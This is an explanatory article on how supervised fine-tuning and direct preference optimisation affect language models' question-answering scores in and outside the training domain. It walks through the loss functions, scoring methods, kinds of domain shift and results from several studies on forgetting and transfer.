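# Why supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation can improve in-domain question answering but not out-of-domain question answering

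## What are supervised fine-tuning, DPO and out-of-domain question answering?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways to train a language model further after it has learned from a large body of general text. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce given answers to given questions. In DPO, it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better than the other. Developers use both methods to improve question answering, and scores usually rise on questions that resemble the training questions. Results on other questions are less predictable, and scores may rise less, stay the same or fall.

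Test questions are in-domain when they share the source, topic and format of the fine-tuning data, and out-of-domain when they differ in at least one of these. A model's earlier training may well have covered an out-of-domain subject many times, and the model often answers such questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce accuracy on these questions as well as fail to improve it.

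### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, describe it as a mapping from a sequence of tokens to a vector of probabilities, one for each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest thinly over everything else. To produce an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

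$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of answer tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The first and longest stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights so that a huge collection of text becomes probable. The result is good at continuing text, which is not the same as answering. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and carries on with the same question about Germany and Italy. SFT corrects this. Developers collect prompts with answers they consider good, and minimise the negative log-probability of those answers:

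$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

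Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt tokens so that only the answer tokens count towards the loss, as Lambert explains. Developers also use a lower learning rate. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

The loss is computed only on the questions and answers in the dataset. Making a different wording of the same fact more likely does not reduce the loss, and because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the dataset's answer lowers the combined probability of all other answers. Training still affects questions outside the dataset because the model uses the same weights for every question. An update made for a question about chemistry also slightly changes the probabilities of answers about history.

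Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while keeping the original weights fixed. This reduces the memory that training requires and limits the kind of change that fine-tuning can make.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). A person or another model labels which answer is preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

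To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends on the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these chances, and DPO depends on this property.

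Before DPO, developers used preference data in two stages. They fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective was

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

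The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. The penalty uses KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Rafailov and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the model can drift to answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

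DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating answers during training. The derivation has four steps.

1. The objective has an exact solution. One can rewrite it as a KL divergence between $\pi$ and a particular distribution, plus a term that does not involve $\pi$. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two coincide, so the best model is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\big)$. In words, take the reference model and tilt it towards high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is too expensive to estimate in practice.
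2. Write $\rho^*(x,y)$ for the probability of an answer under the best model divided by its probability under the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$.
3. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers share the prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the troublesome term cancels.
4. Replace $\pi^*$ with the model under training, and choose weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

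The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma\Big( \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l) \Big) \big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compares an answer's current probability with its probability under the reference model, and β times the logarithm of that ratio is the answer's implicit reward. The two models are usually identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 4. The expression in the large brackets becomes 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes,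 so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

Each DPO training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. A pair gets a large weight when the model still ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, and a small weight once the model has separated the two well. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

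Beta controls the trade-off between fitting the pairs and staying close to the reference model. For the formula to imply an 88% chance that the preferred answer wins, the gap between the two log-ratios must reach 20 when β is 0.1, but only 4 when β is 0.5, so a low β allows the model to move much further from the reference. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. The loss compares the model with its reference only on the prompts and answers in the dataset, so it does not directly measure how far the model has moved on other questions.

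### On-policy and off-policy data

In the original DPO procedure, the reference model generates both answers in a pair, and people then mark the better one. Rafailov and colleagues recognised that developers would rather reuse public preference datasets, whose answers may come from a different model. If the SFT model that produced those answers is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the model that produced the data.

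Data is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from people or other models. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that acts.) In reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, "on-policy" strictly means answers from the model's current weights, while in preference tuning it is commonly used more loosely to include answers from the checkpoint, or saved copy, that training started from. A fixed DPO dataset can be on-policy in the looser sense, but in the strict sense it stops being on-policy after the first update. Ordinary SFT on answers written by people or copied from a stronger model is off-policy in both senses.

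Developers disagree about how much it matters for DPO whether the answers come from the model being trained. Tülu 3's developers included answers from that model, an open one released in 2024, in a larger pool so that the comparisons would cover text it was likely to produce. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 later took all their preferred answers from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and all their rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. According to Lambert, this choice fits a theory that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

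### Kinds of question answering, and how researchers score them

"Question answering" covers tests that make quite different demands. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares the main variants to exams. In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage that contains the answer. In open-book question answering, it can search a large collection of documents but isn't told where to look. In closed-book question answering, it receives only the question and must rely on knowledge stored in its weights.

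| Kind | What the model receives | What it returns | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question | A name, date or short phrase | Exact match |
| Reading comprehension | The question and a passage | Words from the passage | Exact match or F1 |
| Multiple-choice | The question and a list of options | One option | Accuracy |
| Open-ended | The question, sometimes with background | One or more paragraphs | Win rate by a judge |

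The rows overlap, since a multiple-choice exam with no passage is also closed-book. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021) treats the evidence supplied and the form of the answer as separate dimensions.

*NanoKnow* (2026) compares the same small language models, from the nanochat project, with and without a passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply at every model size when the passage was present, although the relative benefit shrank as the models grew. A fine-tuned model may get better at finding answers in a passage without learning any new facts, and that skill would not help it on a closed-book test, which provides no passage.

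Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to a listed answer, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation, articles and spacing. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both are easy to run and repeatable, but exact match can badly understate what a model knows. Roberts and colleagues inspected 150 closed-book answers to questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, that automatic scoring had marked wrong. Only 62% were wrong. Of the others, 20 expressed a correct answer in different words (such as "April 15th" for "April 15"), 20 were correct but missing from the list, and 17 were responses to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article the question referred to.

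Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording, but the same model can get different scores depending on the scoring method. A tester can have the model write a letter and check it, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the options without generating anything. Those probabilities can be for the options' letters or for their full text. Lambert observes that scores can drop sharply when a test requires a fixed phrase before the answer and the model does not supply it. Fine-tuning often changes how a model formats its answers, so a change in score may reflect the form of an answer, its content, or both.

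Open-ended answers are the hardest to score, because a question can have many good answers. Automatic word-overlap measures do poorly. Rogers and colleagues cite a finding that, on a set of long explanatory answers, a system could get high overlap scores even when it worked from irrelevant documents. Many researchers now use a second language model as a judge. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave GPT-5-nano the trained model's answer and one that people had preferred, in random order, and reported the percentage of times it chose the trained model's answer, called the win rate. On a sample of questions, the judge agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (69–77%). But a win rate measures judged helpfulness, so a longer or better organised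 answer can win without being more accurate.

### What changes between training and test

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, acknowledges that "domain" has no precise definition in research on language. For question answering, it helps to distinguish changes in topic, source, format and task.

A topic shift changes the subject of the questions and keeps as much else as possible the same. For example, Karouzos and colleagues trained on AskEngineers and tested on AskCulinary, two question-and-answer forums on Reddit. The forums have the same layout, but engineers and cooks also differ in what they accept as a good answer, so even this fairly clean case involves more than a change in vocabulary.

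A shift of source changes who wrote the questions and how. SQuAD and Natural Questions both draw their passages from Wikipedia. Paid workers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at the paragraph that held the answer, whereas Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google because they wanted to know something. Rogers and colleagues report an estimate that nearly half of those queries are ambiguous. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) built a large test around such differences. Ten teams trained systems on six datasets, and the systems were tested on twelve others, with passages from sources such as textbooks, film plots, biomedical abstracts and lecture transcripts. The organisers converted all eighteen datasets to one format, in which every answer is a stretch of words from the passage, so that differences in format would not affect the comparison.

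In a shift of format, the model needs the same knowledge but must answer in a different form. For example, a model trained to pick a letter must now write a sentence, or the reverse. In a shift of task, the model must perform a different operation, such as summarising or classifying. The boundary can be hard to see because almost any task can be phrased as a question. "What is the sentiment of this review?" looks like question answering but is classification. Rogers and colleagues recommend checking how easily the questions could be replaced with arbitrary labels. If a few labels would do, the question is only a format for another task. The distinction has practical consequences. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied new domains and new tasks across five language tasks, and found that models fine-tuned to generate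 text generalised differently from models fine-tuned to classify it.

Shifts can also be classified by which probability distribution changes. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of questions and $p(y \mid x)$ the distribution of correct answers to a given question. In a covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes, so the questions are new but a given question keeps the same correct answers. In a label shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. In a full shift, both change. A closed-book test on a new topic is mostly a covariate shift, since the capital of Peru does not depend on the dataset. A change from exact match to a judge's preference is closer to a label shift, because a one-word answer that is ideal for exact match may lose when a judge chooses.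 In that case, even a model that has learned its training data perfectly will fail, and the failure is weak evidence that it lacks knowledge.

### Generalisation gap and transfer

Researchers commonly use two measures of out-of-domain performance. The generalisation gap is a model's in-domain score minus its out-of-domain score. Transfer is the out-of-domain score after fine-tuning minus that of the starting model, which is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Negative transfer means that training made the model worse on out-of-domain questions. The following numbers are invented.

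| Model | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score | Generalisation gap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 55 | −5 | – |
| Version A | 70 | 52 | 18 | −3 |
| Version B | 70 | 58 | 12 | +3 |

Both fine-tuned versions gained 20 points in-domain and now have a sizeable gap, but only version A got worse out-of-domain. Version B improved on both tests, and its gap grew because it improved more in-domain. In general, the gap grows by the in-domain gain minus the transfer, so successful training on a narrow dataset will widen it even when nothing has gone wrong. Having no gap doesn't rule out a loss either, since a version that scored 54 on both tests would still have lost a point out-of-domain.

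A model can also have a gap between domains before fine-tuning. In the forum experiment of Karouzos and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, started with a win rate of 54.59% on engineering questions and 61.37% on cooking questions, a gap of −6.78 points. In the same study's summarisation test, on Reddit posts and news articles, Llama's starting gap was 29.01 points and OLMo-3-7B's was 2.64. Someone who measured the gap only after fine-tuning could easily attribute it to the training when it was already there.

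Transfer avoids this problem because it compares two models on one test, so the difficulty of the test cancels out. It requires scoring the starting model with the same prompt and scoring rule. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* said in 2022 that this comparison is easy to make for models fine-tuned on one set of tasks and tested on another, but that few studies made it.

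## What happens to scores on unseen question sets after supervised fine-tuning?

Early research on SFT for reading comprehension mostly measured the generalisation gap, because many models of that period could not answer questions until fine-tuning gave them an output layer for the task. Newer models can answer questions before fine-tuning, so researchers can measure transfer, and some have found average losses of more than 30 points. The largest losses tend to occur on tests that require freely written answers, and they depend heavily on the training settings.

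### Reading-comprehension models up to 2022

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. Most of the models learned the task from SQuAD, which uses passages from Wikipedia. The paper then tested them on 15 other datasets, whose passages included New York Times articles, Amazon reviews, film plots, school textbooks and medical papers. In every case the model received a passage and a question, and the score was F1.

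Almost every model did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Fully fine-tuned models that did better on SQuAD usually did better on the other datasets too, by a predictable amount. On a log-odds scale, a plot of their SQuAD scores against their average scores on the other datasets was close to a straight line. Models with different architectures lay on the same line, and larger models were not consistently above it. LoRA made no noticeable difference, nor did two training methods designed to make models more robust.

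To compare models with different SQuAD scores, Awadalla and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness} = s_{\text{out}} - f(s_{\text{in}})$$

Here $s_{\text{in}}$ is the SQuAD score, $s_{\text{out}}$ is the average score on the other datasets, and $f$ is the trend among fully fine-tuned models. If the trend predicts an $s_{\text{out}}$ of 55 for a model that scores 60, its effective robustness is 5. Zero-shot models and models using in-context learning, whose weights had not changed, were well above the trend. Zero-shot models received only the passage and question, while models using in-context learning also received a few solved examples in the prompt.

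A model can have high effective robustness without a high score. The best fine-tuned model did about as well on the other datasets as the best model using in-context learning, and beat it by more than 10 points on SQuAD. Effective robustness can also fall while out-of-domain scores rise. Increasing the number of training examples for GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024 improved SQuAD scores but lowered effective robustness, which means only that scores on the other datasets did not rise as much as the trend predicted.

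Some datasets did not follow the average pattern. Models did nearly as well on new Wikipedia passages as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with web search results, scores rose much less as SQuAD scores improved, and most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage. On DROP, where many questions require arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly once their SQuAD score passed 70.

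A good result on one unseen dataset may therefore say little about another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples, scored checkpoints on seven other datasets, and removed the part of each score that in-domain performance could predict. The remaining parts showed no consistent pattern, and those for two datasets could rise and fall together in one model but move in opposite directions in another. One 30-billion-weight model scored 96.1% in-domain, 86.0% on a second dataset and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%.

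### New output layers and linear probing

Part of the older generalisation gap may come from the output layer. Many reading-comprehension models received a new one, called a head, with random initial weights, which learned to mark where the answer starts and ends. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generalize for Cross-domain QA*, use a simplified model to explain why this can hurt. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $B$ the pretrained layers that turn inputs into features, $\mathbf{v}$ the new head and $\mathbf{y}$ the correct outputs. The squared error is $\|XB^\top\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{y}\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to the pretrained layers is

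$$\nabla_B = 2\,\mathbf{v}\,(XB^\top\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{y})^\top X$$

If a direction $\mathbf{u}$ is absent from the training inputs, $X\mathbf{u}=0$, so the gradient in that direction is also zero. Training therefore changes the features of inputs similar to the training data, but not those of sufficiently different inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, so it works less well on inputs whose features have not changed.

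Linear probing before fine-tuning is meant to reduce this distortion. Developers first train the head with the pretrained layers frozen, then train the whole model. The head is already useful when the second stage begins, so there is less error to correct by changing the pretrained layers.

Niu and colleagues tested linear probing combined with extra hints in the prompt on CausalQA, a set of questions about causes, divided into consumer, industrial and technology topics. After ordinary fine-tuning on consumer questions, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 78.2 on consumer questions, 72.5 on industrial and 74.6 on technology. The combined method raised these scores by 0.2, 2.6 and 2.8 points. Across all pairs of topics, RoBERTa gained an average of 2.4 points out-of-domain and 0.4 in-domain. Because the cross-topic tests used both changes together, they do not show how much linear probing contributed.

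Current language models usually keep their pretrained output layer during SFT, so the argument about a random head applies less directly to them. Consistent with this, Awadalla and colleagues found that when models were fine-tuned on few examples, those that learned to write the answer with their existing weights were more robust than those with a new head.

### Does the form of the answer explain the losses?

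Fine-tuning can lower a model's scores on unseen datasets even when it adds no new head. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples of a single task, then tested it on other datasets for the same task. Two of the five tasks, summarising and writing a question to match a given paragraph and answer, required free text. On all four unseen datasets for these tasks, the fine-tuned models did worse than the starting model, and more training data did not reliably help. The other three tasks required a label. On unseen datasets for these tasks, the fine-tuned models roughly matched the starting model at sentiment classification and beat it at paraphrase detection and natural language inference.

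Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the range of possible outputs. A sentiment classifier chooses between "positive" and "negative" whether the review is of a film or a restaurant. But a good summary of a news story may differ from a good summary of a peer review in length, style and content, so what a model learns from one dataset can be wrong for the other.

The scoring makes this explanation hard to assess from their main results. For classification, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model could not score lower for answering in the wrong form. For free text, they measured word overlap with a reference answer, which penalises the wrong length or style. They also included solved examples in the starting model's prompt on the free-text tasks. Some of the difference between the classification and free-text results could therefore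 come from the test procedure.

Their cross-task tests give more direct evidence. Models trained on classification scored almost zero at writing summaries or questions, and mostly produced classification labels instead. All the prompts had begun with the same characters, which might have led the models to treat other tasks as classification. When the openings differed, a model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce usable summaries but still failed to write questions, so the shared opening explained only some of the failure.

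In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) tested the role of format by separating it from the rest of what a model learns. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, to answer "True" or "False" in an inference task. Its exact-match score on closed-book TriviaQA fell from 17.58 to 0.15. After only 300 training steps, 90% of its TriviaQA answers were "True" or "False".

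The researchers then split the training into two stages. First they froze the model and trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable numbers placed before the input, which learned most of the answer format. Then they froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it attached. For TriviaQA they removed the soft prompt, and the model scored 17.64, slightly above its starting score. It also did as well on the inference task as a conventionally trained model (92.78% against 92.06%), so learning the task did not require a loss on TriviaQA.

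Format did not explain the whole drop in scores. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on English-to-French translation, its TriviaQA score with four solved examples in the prompt fell from 19.02 to 3.15. The two-stage method raised it only to 15.20. Either the soft prompt had not absorbed all of the format, or translation training had changed something else the model needed to answer the trivia questions.

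In recent models, too, scores fall more on free-form tests than on fixed-choice tests. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, bar exam questions or the use of software tools. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20–49 points on free-form tests and 3–8 points on fixed-choice tests. Even at settings chosen to balance learning against forgetting, training on bar exam questions lowered accuracy on written mathematics from 72.3% to 52.9%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 71.8% to 71.6%.

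Scores can fall even when a test provides fixed answer options. The same bar exam training reduced the model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, from 47.9% to 39.3%. The free-form and fixed-choice tests covered different abilities, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of format. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms, which would help distinguish lost knowledge from difficulty in expressing it.

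### How large are the losses in recent models?

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared eight popular coding models with the models from which they had been fine-tuned. Average accuracy on a programming test rose from 20.1% to 55.5%. Reading comprehension declined on all three tests:

| Test | Starting models | After coding SFT | Transfer |
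|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (English) | 86.1 | 62.5 | −23.6 |
| FQuAD 2.0 (French) | 81.0 | 66.2 | −14.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 95.9 | 62.2 | −33.7 |

These tests supply a passage, so forgotten facts are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The models had become worse at using the passage, following the instructions or giving the answer in a suitable form. Coding is also very different from reading comprehension, so the drop is weaker evidence about what happens when a model is trained on one question set and tested on another.

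Tang and colleagues also trained three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. These models often answered in their trained format even when the input was unrelated to food, and one assigned a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!". On meals described in other languages, their average error fell from 85.6 to 59.6, but they replied in the user's language only 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. The estimation skill carried over to other languages while the ability to reply in them almost disappeared, so an evaluator would need to check both to detect the positive transfer and the severe loss.

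SFT can improve in-domain scores without large losses on other tests, but this can depend on the training settings. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same MMLU training data with two combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each update). With the higher values, MMLU accuracy rose by 9.3 points, but the average on five other tests fell by 33.0. With the lower values, MMLU accuracy rose by 12.1 points and the average on the other tests rose by 0.6. The other tests covered instruction following, mathematics and safety, so they measure general damage better than they measure question answering.

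Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested question answering more directly in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They fine-tuned three models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions, and tested them on the 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Llama3-8B-Instruct's scores fell in all 14 subjects, by as much as 11.97% in engineering and as little as 0.26% in history and 0.12% in business. The other two models' scores fell in most subjects.

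| MMLU-Pro subject | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97% | −9.80% | −9.29% |
| Physics | −5.70% | −5.24% | −0.54% |
| Chemistry | −5.39% | −6.36% | −0.62% |
| Law | −3.72% | −0.19% | −1.73% |
| Mathematics | −0.89% | −2.89% | +1.41% |
| Biology | −0.42% | +1.53% | −0.56% |
| History | −0.26% | +0.26% | −0.79% |

Qwen's mathematics results show that fine-tuning does not always improve scores on questions that share a topic with the training data. Its accuracy on another mathematics test, Math-LightEval, rose from 74.7% to 81.3%, but its accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro fell. The two tests differ in source and form, and multiple-choice mathematics was apparently different enough from LIMO to count as out-of-domain.

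The training was also short, with fewer than 50 updates per model (817 examples, 256 per update, ten passes through the data). Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that training on long worked solutions can first lower scores in other domains and later raise them, so some of the score drops after LIMO training might have shrunk or reversed with more updates.

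### Can anyone predict which subjects will suffer?

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the changes without fine-tuning the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as a type of mathematical reasoning.

In the first of two steps, they gave the starting model LIMO questions with and without two solved LIMO problems in the prompt, and picked out the 100 features that changed most. They assumed that solved examples in a prompt affect the same features as training on them would. For Qwen, 57 of these 100 features were also among the 100 that changed most during fine-tuning.

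Next, they measured how strongly each MMLU-Pro subject involved those features. They compared the features' activity on the subject's questions with and without five solved examples from that subject:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_{j \in D} \big( h_j(c, x) - h_j(x) \big)^2$$

$D$ is the set of 100 features, $h_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, $x$ is a question and $c$ is the set of solved examples. A high score means the subject relies on features that fine-tuning is likely to alter.

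The score correlated with the size of the actual change at 0.81 for Llama, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.77 for Gemma, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For Qwen, a simple measure of how closely each subject's internal representations resembled those of the training data had a correlation of only 0.11, so overall resemblance was a poor guide to which subjects would change.

The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction. In the LIMO experiment, nearly all the changes were losses, so a large predicted change usually meant a large drop, but that would not hold for training that helps some subjects and harms others. The correlations also cover only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. Leaving out the subjects in between tends to make a correlation look stronger, so the method may be less accurate across a full set of subjects.

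The predictions were still useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law questions to Qwen's LIMO training. Engineering scores, which had fallen most, improved substantially as the share of engineering questions grew. Law scores had barely changed before and gained little. Qwen itself had produced the answers to the added questions before fine-tuning, so much of the engineering loss was avoidable without teaching the model anything it could not already produce.

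### A smaller gain, no gain and a loss

Papers use "failure to generalise" for all three of these outcomes. One of the models that Joshi and colleagues trained on chemistry questions had all three:

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (in-domain) | 33.9 | 68.6 | +34.6 | Large gain |
| Writing code | 60.1 | 65.9 | +5.8 | Smaller gain |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.5 | −0.3 | No gain |
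| Following instructions | 73.3 | 64.2 | −9.0 | Loss |

The model lost an average of only 1.4 points across nine tests outside chemistry, but that average includes both an improvement in coding and a decline in instruction following. A change of 0.3 points on MMLU is too small to call a loss, because with 13,539 questions each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

A smaller gain on unseen question sets than on in-domain ones requires only that some of what the model learned was specific to the training questions. If there is no gain, the training may have taught nothing relevant to the new questions, or a benefit and a harm may have cancelled out. A loss means that training interfered with something the starting model could do. The outcome can depend on the amount of training data. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that in closed-book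 tests of LLaMA-3 models, accuracy peaked at 240 training examples and often fell significantly with more.

Scores on unseen question sets can fall for different reasons. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) separates catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge or skills, from over-specialisation, in which it applies the training format where it does not belong but may keep the underlying knowledge. For example, a model that answers a trivia question with "True" is wrong, but its answer does not show whether it still knows the fact. Overfitting is a third problem, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new questions from the same domain.

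## Does DPO transfer better or worse than supervised fine-tuning?

Neither method transfers better in every test. On factual questions with one right answer, DPO has raised scores on unseen tests more than SFT, most clearly when the model being trained wrote both answers in each preference pair. When a judge compared answers for helpfulness, one model did slightly better out-of-domain after DPO, but another did much better after SFT alone.

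### From engineering questions to cooking questions

Karouzos and colleagues compared SFT with five preference methods on the same shift in topic. They trained two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on AskEngineers and tested them on new questions from both AskEngineers and AskCulinary. One version of each model received only SFT. Others went through SFT and then a preference method. Besides DPO, the preference methods were:

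- KTO, which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs.
- ORPO, which adds to the SFT loss a term that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, and uses no reference model.
- PPO, which uses reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.
- GRPO, which resembles PPO but compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

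The first row below gives the starting models' win rates. The other rows give the change in percentage points after training on engineering questions only.

| Training | Llama, engineering | Llama, cooking | OLMo, engineering | OLMo, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (win rate) | 54.59 | 61.37 | 60.67 | 57.34 |
| SFT | +6.15 | −1.29 | +0.63 | +7.01 |
| SFT, then DPO | +9.42 | +0.59 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
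| SFT, then KTO | +6.44 | −2.42 | +2.03 | +1.21 |
| SFT, then ORPO | −0.45 | −3.03 | −7.33 | −9.26 |
| SFT, then PPO | +0.51 | −3.32 | +0.31 | +0.81 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +0.30 | +0.63 | +0.78 | +0.96 |

Llama improved in-domain and barely changed out-of-domain, whether it received SFT alone or both SFT and DPO. On a test of 1,000 questions, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so changes of −1.29 and +0.59 points would both be consistent with no effect.

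OLMo behaved differently. SFT on engineering questions raised its cooking score by 7 points, and DPO then removed the gain. But DPO did not improve OLMo's engineering score either, so this run is poor evidence about whether DPO's improvements transfer.

The generalisation gap would give a misleading ranking here because Llama already did better on cooking than on engineering before training. Llama's gap was −2.95 after PPO and 2.05 after DPO, which makes PPO look better, but its cooking score fell by 3.32 points after PPO and rose slightly after DPO.

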